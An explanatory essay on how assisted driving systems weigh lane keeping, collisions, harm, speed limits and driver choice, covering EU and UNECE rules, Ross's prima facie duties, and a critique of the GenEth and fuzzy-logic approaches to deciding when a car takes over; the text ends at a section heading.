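# What an assisted driving system should weigh: lane keeping, collisions, harm, speed limits and the driver's choice

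## What does an assisted driving system do, and what does it have to weigh?

An assisted driving system helps a human driver, who remains responsible for the car and must keep watching the road. Some systems only show a symbol or sound a tone. Others brake or steer for a moment when a crash looks close, and the most capable ones steer and control the speed for long stretches while the driver supervises. A new car usually has several of these systems, and occasionally one works against something the driver is doing for a good reason.

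An everyday example is a driver on a country road who crosses the lane marking to pass a cyclist with plenty of room. She does not indicate, since nobody is behind her to see it. A camera that tracks the white line records much the same movement as when a driver nods off. The software can steer the car back into its lane, but that points it towards the cyclist. If it leaves the wheel alone, it will probably also do so when the driver has nodded off.

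In BikeRadar's *Is lane-keeping car safety tech a danger to cyclists?*, a motoring journalist describes driving a new hatchback and moving out to pass a cyclist when the wheel turned by itself near the white line. This set the car on course for the cyclist, and the journalist had to steer back out. This is a single anecdote, and a software engineer in the same article points out that drivers can easily overpower the system. Indicating also cancels it, though a former police driving instructor in the article rarely signals to pass a cyclist. Still, the European Commission concedes in the preamble to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) that current technology struggles to tell whether a driver means to cross a dashed line. The regulation therefore requires steering corrections only at solid lines, and only warnings at dashed ones. The Commission worried that needless corrections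 would lead drivers to switch the whole system off.

### Four functions and the SAE levels

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the software predicts an imminent collision. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires it in cars and vans in two phases. The first covers obstacles and moving vehicles ahead, and the second adds pedestrians and cyclists.

Lane keeping assistance steers the car or brakes individual wheels to stop the car drifting out of its lane. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, distinguishes two kinds in its *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026). The ordinary kind corrects the car's heading at a marked edge line. Emergency lane keeping is on by default and also responds to an unmarked road edge and to oncoming or overtaking traffic in the next lane.

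Intelligent speed assistance detects the speed limit from signs, maps or both, and informs, warns or restrains a driver who exceeds it.

The fourth function is continuous steering and speed control. Its legal name in UN rules is a driver control assistance system, or DCAS.

Engineers classify such features on a six-level scale, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an educational handout, gives lane centring or adaptive cruise control as examples of Level 1, and the two running together as Level 2. DCAS is Level 2. SAE excludes momentary functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping assistance from the scale because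 a brief intervention does not change the driver's role, but the popular chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) lists emergency braking under Level 0. A level describes the feature in use, not the car, so one car can run at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the next village.

### Who is responsible while the assistance is on

The driver remains responsible for the vehicle when an assisted driving system is switched on. The introduction to *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the DCAS rules from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), says drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must permanently monitor the road and the system. This applies even when the system itself starts a manoeuvre. Manufacturers must design systems that do this to follow national traffic rules, but UNECE accepts that full compliance may not be possible because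 those rules vary so much between countries, and it relies on the driver to comply where the system doesn't. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) likewise makes the driver responsible for obeying the speed limit and treats speed assistance as a "best-effort" aid.

These are rules for approving vehicles. UNECE expressly does not set requirements for drivers, so national law still determines who pays after a crash.

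Another practical problem, which UNECE itself raises, is that drivers tend to supervise the system less closely the better it works. The regulation therefore requires the system to monitor the driver. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds at more than 10 km/h, the system must prompt them to look back. It must make that request more insistent within three more seconds and, if the driver still does not respond, begin bringing the car to a safe stop within a further ten. That adds up to at most 18 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h covers about 650 metres. Emergency braking must stay available throughout. The monitoring tracks the driver's hands, eyes and head, so it cannot detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

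*Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety* (Reuters, in The Business Times, July 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists. Thirty per cent named misunderstanding or misuse of assistance as the leading safety issue, and two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. A brake manufacturer paid for the survey, which measures opinion rather than crashes. An April 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulation, would loosen the supervision rules by letting systems omit prompts to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h.

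### Five steps of intervention

When a system detects a problem, it can respond with different degrees of intervention. Speed assistance is the clearest example because the European rules specify nearly every step. The details below come mostly from the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2021).

1. Inform. The dashboard displays the speed limit, at the latest when the car exceeds it.
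2. Warn. A light flashes within 1.5 seconds. If the driver carries on at a steady speed, a sound or a vibrating pedal follows, after six seconds for a slight excess and after three for an excess of 30 per cent or more. The sound may last at most five seconds, so as not to annoy.
3. Resist. The accelerator pushes back against the driver's foot, for up to 20 seconds.
4. Act, but yield to an override. The car cuts its engine power, and may brake gently, until it is back at the limit. A driver who presses the pedal harder gets the speed back.
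5. Act without yielding. The car stays at the limit however hard the driver presses.

European law rules out the fifth step for all three functions it makes compulsory. Under the European Union's regulation, drivers must be able to exceed the limit despite speed assistance, and to override emergency braking and emergency lane keeping. UNECE likewise gives the driver's input priority over a DCAS. The rules also limit how difficult an override may be. Overpowering the steering must take no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. A manufacturer may not make flooring the accelerator the only way to override speed control, although a driver may choose that setting.

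Each step takes more from the driver because she has to do more to get what she wanted. She can choose not to look at information. A warning takes some of her attention, which she may have needed for the road. Resistance takes effort, which she has to keep up. Once the car acts, the system's course of action happens unless she notices it, works out what is going on and pushes back in time. That is easy enough when the system is controlling speed, but it may not be when the car is next to a cyclist. If a correction moves the car sideways at half a metre per second, a metre of clearance is gone in two seconds. At the fifth step, she has no way to get what she wanted.

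The system's mistakes become more serious in the same order. A misread speed limit sign is a nuisance when the system only displays the limit, but at step five the same error would hold a car at 30 km/h on a motorway with a lorry behind it.

The gentlest step is sometimes not enough. A driver who has fallen asleep won't see a symbol on the dashboard, and one whose foot has slipped onto the wrong pedal needs more than a beep. The steps also overlap in practice. The European Commission counts a steering correction as a form of warning because the driver feels it through the wheel, and a safety engineer at Volvo told BikeRadar that the main purpose of the company's steering "nudges" is to return the driver's attention to driving.

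A driver can override the system for a moment or switch it off for the rest of the drive. In Europe, speed assistance and emergency lane keeping come back on the next time the car starts. Drivers who find a system irritating will switch it off, which is presumably why Euro NCAP has begun to score how smoothly and intuitively lane support works in everyday driving.

### Five considerations

An assisted driving system has to weigh five things. The first is preventing collisions, such as when the car in front stops suddenly while the driver is adjusting the radio. The second is preventing harm to people, such as a child who runs out from between parked cars. The third is staying in lane, which matters when a tired driver drifts towards oncoming traffic. The fourth is keeping to the speed limit, which matters when a driver comes off a fast road into a village still doing 70 where the limit is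 50. The fifth is respecting the driver's choice, since a driver may correctly press on through the pedal's resistance when the camera has picked up a sign meant for the slip road.

In the cyclist case, staying in lane conflicts with preventing harm and respecting the driver's choice. An oncoming car adds the risk of a collision on the other side. As the engineer describes it, Volvo's design first nudges the car away from the cyclist if the gap looks too tight, then nudges it back if it is about to cross the line. This assumes that the driver doesn't want to hit the cyclist and that crossing into the next lane would be an accident. Both are reasonable guesses about most drivers, but the second is wrong when the driver is crossing on purpose.

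Collisions and harm are listed separately because a collision here means damage to things, while harm means injury to people, and either can happen without the other. A car that scrapes a bollard at walking pace has had a collision but hurt nobody. A car that brakes violently for a plastic bag may injure a passenger without touching anything, and one that passes too close can frighten a cyclist into the ditch. Most of the time, though, collisions and harm go together, and UNECE treats them together when it requires a system that detects a risk of collision to aim to avoid it or reduce its severity.

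Minimizing collisions and minimizing harm can also require opposite actions. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the car can avoid him only by steering into a parked van at low speed. Either choice causes one collision, but hitting the pedestrian would cause far more injury. Or suppose braking cannot prevent the car from hitting the pedestrian but can cut the impact speed from 50 km/h to 20 km/h. There is still one collision, but the pedestrian may well live.

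The distinction also affects what gets measured. UNECE defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision that injures someone badly enough to need medical help or sets off airbags or similar protection. This definition excludes injuries to passengers from hard braking without a collision.

### Duties that hold by default

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross described a structure that fits this kind of problem in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He thought that people have several basic duties, including keeping promises, not harming others, helping them and making up for past wrongs, and that no single principle underlies them all. He called these prima facie duties. Each one counts whenever it applies, but a stronger one can outweigh it, so what a person ought to do, all things considered, depends on how the duties balance in that case. In his example, someone who has promised to meet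 a friend for a trivial purpose may break the appointment to help the victims of an accident. The promise still matters, so that person owes the friend some amends.

Duties belong to the people who design, approve and drive a car, not to the car itself, and the software applies whatever balance the designers chose. Ross's list of duties doesn't mention lane markings or speed limits, but he did discuss obedience to the law, which he derived from more basic duties, partly because laws serve the general good. That seems about right for a lane marking, which deserves weight mostly because of what happens to people when drivers ignore it.

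A system that followed one simple rule instead of weighing several concerns would fail in some situations. If it never left the lane, it could hit a cyclist in its path. If it always did what the driver did, it couldn't help a driver who had fallen asleep. If it tried to avoid every possible collision, it would brake for shadows in case they were obstacles.

"Minimise the expected harm to people" is a much better rule, because it explains why lanes and speed limits matter. But to follow it, the software would need a reliable estimate of injury risk for every small change of speed or position, which it does not have. Lanes and limits roughly summarise what tends to be dangerous, so they are useful when that estimate is poor. The rule also gives the driver's choice no weight of its own, so it would require holding every car to 30 km/h if that reduced injuries.

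Regulators already write some requirements in a somewhat Rossian way, so that they hold unless something defeats them. UNECE separates what a system "shall" do, which it always expects, from what a system "shall aim to" do, which may not always be appropriate or achievable. For example, a system shall give the driver a way to override it, and shall aim to avoid a collision it detects. Some of this is ordinary engineering caution about sensors and wet roads, so the wording doesn't imply a moral theory.

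An obvious objection to Ross is that he doesn't rank duties. He thought some generally weigh more than others, such as not harming people over helping them, but he left the final balance to the judgment of the person facing the situation. A lane-keeping system cannot rely on that judgment, so someone has to decide in advance how much extra room for a cyclist justifies a given lane departure, and specify it precisely enough for a computer to apply at 90 km/h.

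## Can a rule for taking over from the driver be learned from agreed cases?

One way to get that specification is to collect situations in which ethicists already agree on the right action, and have software work out a rule that fits their judgments. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wrote a program called GenEth to do this and tried it in four areas, including assisted driving. In *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), they imagine a driver who is speeding, straying out of the lane or about to hit something, and ask whether the car should take over. A journal version followed in 2018.

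Ross left no principle for settling conflicts between duties, and the method starts from that gap. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, point out that defenders of prima facie duties nevertheless held that in a particular case it is obvious which duty should win. If that is right, the verdicts on particular cases can serve as data, and the missing principle is whatever reproduces them. The Andersons expect ethicists to agree more readily on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other. Where ethicists have no consensus, they think a machine should not be making the decision at all. (Whether ethicists should have the last word is a separate question.)

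In the driving dilemma, the car can only take control or leave the driver alone. It cannot warn the driver or stiffen the pedal, so the example is cruder than the systems now on the road.

### Actions as lists of numbers

GenEth describes an action by its ethically relevant features, such as harm or respect for autonomy. Each feature has an integer value, positive if the action has the feature and negative if it lacks it, with larger numbers for greater degrees. For each feature there is a duty to maximise or minimise it. An action's score on a duty is positive if it satisfies the duty, negative if it violates it and zero if the duty is not involved. For a duty to minimise, the score is the feature's value with its sign flipped, so an action with a harm of 2 scores −2 on the duty to minimise harm.

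The driving example avoids sign flips because the Andersons word all five features as good things. These features are the five considerations already introduced, with harm narrowed to imminent harm. Each action is a list of five integers, for collisions, lane keeping, the driver's autonomy, the speed limit and imminent harm, in that order.

GenEth compares two actions by subtracting the second action's list from the first's. The resulting duty differentials show how much better or worse the first action does on each duty. These are the six cases, with the scores the Andersons gave them.

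| Case | Take control | Leave the driver alone | Better action | Differentials (better minus worse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to get round an object | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Leave alone | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. The driver weaves in and out of the lane on an empty road | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. The driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Leave alone | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
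| 4. The driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind and no room to change lanes | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5. The driver is far over the limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. The driver is about to hit a person, has not braked and cannot change lanes | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

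In the hospital case, a car that takes control keeps to the speed limit (1), overrules the driver (−1) and delays the passenger's treatment (−1). Leaving the driver alone reverses all three scores. The ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone, so GenEth subtracts the scores for taking control from the scores for leaving the driver alone. Lane keeping and collisions score zero under both actions, so their differences are zero. The difference is 1 − (−1) = 2 for harm, −1 − 1 = −2 for the speed limit and 1 − (−1) = 2 for autonomy. The result is (0, 0, 2, −2, 2), which means that leaving the driver alone is two points better on harm and autonomy and two points worse on the speed limit.

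Gross speeding works the same way with bigger numbers. Taking control scores 2 on the speed limit and leaving the driver alone scores −2, so the differential is 2 − (−2) = 4. The differential for autonomy is −1 − 1 = −2. The result is (0, 0, −2, 4, 0). Harm is zero because the feature covers only imminent harm and nobody is in the way yet, even though driving far over the limit endangers people.

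Some of the other scores need closer examination. In case 1 both actions score −1 on lane keeping, so the car would apparently also leave the lane to get round the object if it took over. The case therefore compares only who steers, not whether to leave the lane. In case 4 the Andersons don't say what the car would do if it took over, but presumably it would ease off the brake and hit the bale, which is better than letting the vehicle behind ram the driver. The scores also treat that ramming (−2 on harm) as worse than running over a pedestrian in case 6 (−1), which is hard to defend.

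### How GenEth learns the rule

GenEth uses inductive logic programming. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which concerns legal decisions, defines this technique as a search for a set of rules that explains given examples using background knowledge. GenEth's examples are the differentials. Each case also supplies a second example, because swapping the two actions reverses every sign. The Andersons call the original a positive case, where the first action is better, and the swapped version a negative case, where the first action is worse.

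The rule consists of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for each duty's differential. A clause covers a case if the case reaches all of those minimums. One action is preferable to another if at least one clause covers the comparison:

p(a₁, a₂) is true if, for some clause j, Δdᵢ ≥ vᵢⱼ for every duty i.

Here Δdᵢ is the differential for duty i, and vᵢⱼ is the lower bound that clause j sets for it. GenEth searches for bounds that cover every positive case and no negative cases.

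*GENETH*, an earlier paper on the program by Anderson and Anderson, shows the learning step with a single duty. The duty's scores run from −1 to 1, so its differential, Δd, runs from −2 to 2. GenEth begins with the rule Δd ≥ −2, which every comparison satisfies. It then raises the bound to −1, and stops because the new rule excludes the negative case at −2 and keeps the positive case at 2.

The rule Δd = 2 would fit the two cases equally well, but it would fail when one action satisfies the duty and the alternative is neutral (Δd = 1). The looser rule gets that case right, but it also ranks an action above an equally good one, because their difference of 0 is above the rule's lower bound of −1. The Andersons therefore call GenEth's verdicts on new cases provisional. If the ethicist enters the equal case as a negative example, the bound rises to 1.

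With several duties, a raised bound can shut out a positive case along with a negative one. GenEth then adds a new clause, starting from the lowest possible bounds, to pick up what the old one lost. The driving cases show this happening:

1. After case 1 the whole rule is "autonomy at least −1", since autonomy is the only thing that differs.
2. The mirror image of case 2 is (0, −2, 2), which satisfies that rule and shouldn't. GenEth adds "lane keeping at least −1" to the clause. Case 2 itself still needs covering, because its autonomy differential is −2, so GenEth opens a second clause, "lane keeping at least 1". A bound of zero would not do there, because it would let in the mirror image of case 1.
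3. Case 3 introduces the speed limit and harm, but the existing rule already gives the right answer and GenEth leaves it as it is.
4. Case 4 stretches the scales for collisions and harm to run from −2 to 2. GenEth adds a clause, "collisions at least 1", and puts a condition on harm into the autonomy clause.

From all six cases GenEth arrives at five clauses. One action is preferable to another if any of these holds:

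1. It is at least 1 better on lane keeping.
2. It is at least 1 better on preventing collisions.
3. It is at least 1 better on preventing harm.
4. It is at least 1 better on the speed limit and no more than 1 worse on harm.
5. It is no more than 1 worse on lane keeping, autonomy, the speed limit or harm.

The principle fits its training cases, since each of the six satisfies at least one clause and none of their mirror images satisfies any. Clause 5 covers case 1, clause 1 covers case 2, and clause 4 covers gross speeding (case 5). Clause 3 covers both the hospital drive and the person in the road, and case 4 satisfies clauses 2 and 3. The Andersons' list instead assigns case 1 to clause 4 and case 5 to clause 5. The program evidently numbers the last two clauses in the opposite order from the printed version, which doesn't change the rule.

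One advantage of the method is that a developer can trace a clause back to the cases behind it. Clause 4 includes a condition on harm because of the hospital drive. Without that condition, the clause would have the car take control from that driver too. A developer could not get this kind of explanation from learned weights alone. The Andersons also avoid weights because, they say, their earlier work proved simple linear weights insufficient to represent how duties interact.

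The six cases don't settle every bound, though. Clause 5 tolerates a speed limit differential of −1, but a bound of −3 would have fitted the ethicists' verdicts on all six just as well. The difference matters for a driver who is only slightly over the limit, such as one doing 53 in a 50 zone. Suppose slight speeding scores 1 and −1, as speeding did in the hospital case. Taking control then comes out at (0, 0, −2, 2, 0). Clause 4 covers this and no clause covers the reverse, so the car takes over. With a bound of −3, clause 5 would cover the reverse as well, and neither action would win.

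### The test on five ethicists

To check the learned principles, the Andersons gave 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists and compared their answers with GenEth's. They call this an Ethical Turing Test. Eight questions were about assisted driving, and the rest covered medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, and search and rescue. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. The treatment questions caused the most disagreement, and the Andersons report a particularly clear consensus in the other three areas, including driving.

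These figures overstate the program's performance. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth on every question. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. The other four disagreed with it 3, 3, 4 and 7 times. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases that GenEth had trained on, so its answers to them were the verdicts it had been given. Agreement on those cases is evidence that other ethicists share the verdicts, but not that GenEth handles new cases well.

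For driving, an even higher proportion of the questions, six out of eight, were training cases. The two new questions were about a driver slightly over the speed limit and a driver braking for a hay bale with nobody behind. The second is easy because, if the driver's braking works as well as the car's would, only autonomy differs, as in case 1. The evidence that the driving principle extends to new situations is therefore limited to two questions and five people.

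*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, recommends a stronger test, using collections of cases that are typical of a domain and have answers its experts agree on. It warns that even experts can rationally disagree. For driving, crash investigators and driving instructors might choose the test cases without seeing the training cases.

### Lane keeping against harm

Such people would probably quickly think of a case where somebody is standing in the road, the driver has frozen and it is too late to stop, but the next lane is clear. Should the car swerve?

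Taking control and swerving leaves the lane (−1), overrules the driver (−1) and saves the person (2). Doing nothing keeps the lane (1), respects the driver's autonomy (1) and hits the person (−2). Collisions score zero for both options, as in case 6, because that feature covers damage to vehicles. The differentials for swerving are (0, −2, −2, 0, 4).

Clause 3 requires at least 1 on harm and swerving has 4, so the principle ranks swerving above staying in lane. When the comparison is reversed, staying in lane scores (0, 2, 2, 0, −4). Clause 1 requires at least 1 on lane keeping and staying has 2, so the principle also ranks staying above swerving.

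Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, say this means there is "no ethical justification to choose one over the other". In the Andersons' 2015 account, a system may pick freely among equally preferable actions. Taken literally, this allows the car to stay in its lane and run the person over. Nobody would accept that, and surely the Andersons wouldn't either. They say that so few cases cannot capture all the ways the duties interact.

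The tie arises because no training case set lane keeping against harm. The two actions differ on lane keeping only in Case 2, where only the driver's autonomy weighs against it, so the training cases did not require GenEth to attach any other condition to the lane clause. Case 6 could have required one, but the Andersons stipulated that the driver cannot change lanes.

The case of the cyclist on the country road also ends in a tie. A car that pulls the driver back scores 1 on lane keeping, −1 on autonomy and −1 on harm, and a car that leaves her alone scores the opposite on each. The harm clause therefore favors leaving her alone, while the lane clause favors pulling her back.

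How common are such ties? The five duties make ten pairs. Set two duties against each other by two points each way, hold the other three equal, and the printed clauses settle only four of the ten. Lane keeping, the speed limit and harm each beat autonomy, and harm beats the speed limit. The other six pairs tie:

- lane keeping and harm
- lane keeping and collisions
- lane keeping and the speed limit
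- collisions and harm
- collisions and the speed limit
- collisions and autonomy

The last pair is the most surprising, because a driver about to hit an empty parked car, with no risk to anyone, is close to the standard example of when a car should brake. Clause 2 covers braking, but clause 5 has no condition on collisions, so it also covers leaving the driver alone. Case 4 might have prevented this, since it is the only case where the two actions differ on collisions. But they also differ on harm in that case, and the condition on harm was enough to get the answer right.

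Adding a third action causes a further problem. Suppose the car facing the person in the road could also brake in its lane, which would reduce the injury without preventing it. Braking beats doing nothing, as in case 6, but swerving ties with both. The Andersons describe the ranking as transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Here doing nothing is at least as good as swerving, and swerving is at least as good as braking, but doing nothing is worse than braking. A sorting routine that compares neighbours would leave the list "do nothing, swerve, brake" unchanged, with "do nothing" at the top.

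### Repairing the clause with a seventh case

The remedy is to give GenEth the missing case. An ethicist enters the person in the road with swerving as the right answer. Clause 3 already covers the positive case, (0, −2, −2, 0, 4). The mirror image, (0, 2, 2, 0, −4), is now a negative case that clause 1 wrongly covers, so GenEth has to raise one of that clause's bounds. Only harm will do, because raising any other bound far enough would also lose case 2. A harm bound of −3 is enough to shut out −4, and the clause becomes:

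It is at least 1 better on lane keeping and no more than 3 worse on harm.

Case 2 still satisfies this, since nobody is at risk there. Staying in lane no longer beats swerving, and the car swerves.

The cyclist's case still ties, because pulling her back is only 2 worse on harm, which is within the new bound. If the ethicist had scored the person in the road at 1 and −1, as the Andersons did in case 6, the mirror image would have had −2 on harm. The bound would then have had to rise to −1, and the same repair would have settled the cyclist's case too. The reach of the repair therefore depends on how severe the ethicist makes the example, and GenEth learns the most from the mildest case that still has a clear answer.

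The program partly helps to find gaps by prompting its user for cases that involve combinations of duties not yet in the principle. It also detects contradictions, where two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. The user must then change a verdict, name a feature that distinguishes the cases, or widen a scale so that the scores differ. In the medical example in the earlier GENETH paper, small and large benefits to a patient came to have different scores in this way.

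Still, with the scales as they stand after six cases, the differentials can take 18,225 combinations, and the six cases and their mirror images account for only 12. A computer could quickly check every combination and list the ties for a developer to take to the ethicists, but this would not catch cases where the principle gives a clear answer that is wrong.

### Where the scores come from

Everything so far assumes that the scores are already known. In case 4, the Andersons stipulate that the system can tell that the vehicle behind will hit the driver's car and that there is no room to change lanes. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, similarly found that the systems they reviewed either interpret evidence in very simple ways or are given the relevant facts, and that research focuses on the reasoning that follows. They also point out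 that this reasoning often has to happen in real time; a car at 90 km/h travels 25 metres every second.

The Andersons' later work on a robot that assists elderly people does include this step. As Liao and colleagues describe it, the robot starts from ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "battery low" or "patient refused medication". A decision tree uses these to score six actions on seven duties, and a learned principle of ten clauses sorts the actions. The tree comes from examples that the project's ethicist supplied, so the scores depend on human judgment, as the verdicts do.

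Yes-or-no perceptions may be good enough for a battery, but they suit driving less well, because the gap to a cyclist can be anything from ten centimetres to three metres and the camera's estimate of it may be uncertain. The Andersons recognise this difficulty. They leave time and probability to whatever component supplies the scores, and suggest that the principle itself might one day include probabilities.

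### Narayanan's graded alternative

Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to…*, objects to learning from such scores. He finds it unclear how the method could handle missing or inexact values, or a feature that varies continuously, such as how desirable it is to respect the driver's autonomy as the sensor readings change. He also worries that scores supplied by people will carry their biases. He is criticizing "binary" features in chapters the Andersons published in 2011, so his objection does not quite fit GenEth, whose integers can take more than two values. But integer scores still change in steps, so either a driver 1 km/h over the limit gets the same score as one 15 km/h over, or at some speed in between, one extra km/h changes the score.

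Narayanan instead uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. His car has three sensor readings: distance to the vehicle in front, position in the lane, and speed. Each reading can be both "low risk" and "high risk" to some degree. Speed is entirely low risk up to 40 mph. Above that, its degree of high risk rises steadily to 1 at 80 mph, so 60 mph is half low risk and half high risk. Distance and lane position have risk scales from 1 to 10, with steeper curves.

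The readings go to two reasoners. One rates taking control as right or wrong, which Narayanan links to duty. The other rates it as good or bad, which he links to consequences, particularly the effect on the driver's autonomy. Each reasoner has two principles. Taking control is wrong (or bad) if all three readings are low risk, and right (or good) if all three are high risk. A principle applies only as strongly as its weakest condition. At 70 mph, with a lane reading of 7.5 and a distance reading of 8, the degrees of high risk are 0.75, 0.5 and 1, so "taking control is right" holds to degree 0.5.

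A controller combines the two results into one number on a scale from 1 to 10, which Narayanan divides into three classes. Below 5 there is no ethical reason to take control, from 5 to just under 6 is a grey area, and at 6 or above the car should take over. The car can use the same classes to decide when to hand control back, once the number has dropped below 5 again.

He then ran a simulation in which the three readings rose and fell at different rates. Of 308 samples, 227 fell in the lowest class, 20 in the grey area and 61 in the highest. A separate program learned rules from these samples and classified all of them correctly. Its rule for taking over requires a distance reading of at least 5, a lane reading of about 8 or more, and a speed above 66 mph.

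The training data come from Narayanan's curves and his six principles, so perfect classification shows only that the second program recovered what he had put into the first. No ethicist or driver judged any of the 308 samples. Narayanan considers it an advantage that the system generates its own data, with no people to bias it, but he says he chose the parameters for demonstration and leaves the real choice to designers. The moral judgment lies in that choice, however uncontroversial the principles are. His speed curve, for instance, ignores the speed limit, so 35 mph counts as entirely low risk even outside a school. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) identifies this kind of sensitivity to context as something current systems still lack in everyday driving.

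The reasoner meant to protect the driver's autonomy has a similar gap. It receives the same three risk readings as the other reasoner and no information about what the driver is trying to do, so it can't distinguish a driver who is passing a cyclist from one who has fallen asleep.

His approach can also produce a kind of tie. A car might be travelling at 90 mph, perfectly centred in its lane, and closing on a stopped lorry. Distance and speed are high risk but lane position is low risk, so neither "all three high" nor "all three low" applies to any degree. The result should therefore be 5.5, the middle of the scale, and the learned rule for the grey area does place both reasoners at exactly 5.5. That result does not indicate whether the system should take over, even though the car is about to crash. Finer measurement would not help, because the approach lacks a principle for readings that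 point in different directions.

The two methods could be combined, with graded readings supplying the scores and agreed cases setting the bounds. GenEth's clauses compare differentials with lower bounds, and a bound of 1 can be applied to a differential of 1.3 as well as to a whole number. The learning step, however, would need increments smaller than 1. Someone would also still have to give GenEth the case in which lane keeping and harm conflict.

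## When should the car keep to its lane, and when may it leave it?

GenEth could not settle that case because its lane clause rewards staying between the lines whatever happens to anyone else. To write a better clause, a designer has to consider what lanes are for. Two cars approaching each other on a country road, each at 90 km/h, close at 50 metres per second and pass with perhaps a metre or two between them. Neither driver slows down, because each expects the other to stay on their own side. The centre line keeps the cars apart and makes each driver predictable to the other. The edge line marks where the tarmac ends and the ditches and trees begin.

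Both lines matter because they protect people, so the duty to stay in lane should weaken when crossing a line would protect people better. When a driver comes up behind a cyclist on an otherwise empty road, moving over makes the cyclist safer, and nobody is relying on her to keep to her side. On a blind bend, an oncoming driver she cannot see may be relying on her to stay in lane. The Andersons' example of a driver weaving on an empty road fits this view, even though nobody else is there to protect, because weaving matters mainly as a sign that the driver is drunk or half asleep, and the road won't stay empty.

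The law often makes the same allowance. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) quotes the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model text that US states adapt, under which drivers must stay within a single lane "as nearly as practicable" and move out only after checking that it is safe. The paper also cites *Leming v. Texas* (2016), in which a Texas court said that a driver commits no offence by prudently straying a little to avoid a fallen branch or a wandering cyclist.

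There is still a good case for having software treat staying in the lane as a rule instead of reconsidering it at every moment. Lanes make drivers predictable only if nearly everyone stays in them, and a car that left its lane whenever it calculated a small gain would make traffic less predictable.

Goodall (2016) points out in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* that a car will rarely be certain the other lane is clear. It might be 98 per cent sure, or 99.99 per cent, and engineers have to decide in advance how sure it must be before crossing the centre line. If its estimates are accurate, a car that crosses once a week at 98 per cent would meet an oncoming vehicle about once a year. At 99.99 per cent, it would meet one about once in 190 years. Goodall adds that the threshold might reasonably be lower for avoiding a fallen pedestrian than for avoiding a plastic bag.

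These are reasons for caution when the software proposes to cross the line. They are much weaker reasons to stop a driver who is already crossing it, because she usually knows why she is crossing, and the software often can't detect her reason.

### How lane keeping assistance decides

A camera behind the windscreen picks out the lane markings, and software works out the car's position between them and the angle at which it is heading. From these it estimates the time to line crossing, which is how long the car will take to reach the line if nothing changes:

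time to line crossing = distance to the line ÷ sideways speed

At 90 km/h, a car angled one degree from its lane moves sideways at about 0.44 metres per second. If its front wheel is half a metre from the line, the wheel will reach the line in a little over a second. When the estimated time to reach the line drops below a threshold, the system warns the driver or steers. It steers by using the power-steering motor to apply a small torque towards the middle of the lane.

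How far the car may drift before the system steps in is a compromise. Most lanes are nearly twice as wide as a car, as Goodall notes, so a centred car has a bit less than half its own width to spare on each side. Stepping in early will pester a driver who deliberately uses most of that space to stay clear of parked cars, but stepping in late leaves little room to save one who has fallen asleep.

Time to line crossing is the same for a drift and for a deliberate move, so the software needs other evidence of what the driver intends, and the clearest is the indicator. A sensor in the steering column measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel, and a firm turn towards the line suggests she means to cross it. Braking or accelerating suggests at least that she is awake and reacting to something.

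All of these signals can mislead. Many drivers don't indicate when they pass a cyclist, and a dozing driver's arm can pull on the wheel. Torque sensing also works less well for good drivers. Someone who notices the cyclist late and swerves produces an unmistakable torque, while someone who sees the cyclist early and eases out over a hundred metres looks much like a driver drifting off. A system that also detects the cyclist is more likely to tell the two apart, because the cyclist explains the movement.

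The European rule that requires corrective steering only at solid lines uses the type of line as a rough guide to intent, since drivers often cross dashed lines on purpose and solid ones much less often. If the system steers against a driver who means to cross, the driver has to overpower it. The European rule limits the force this takes to 50 newtons, or about 9.5 newton metres of torque on a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, which a driver holding the wheel properly can easily manage.

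### A stopped van and a solid line

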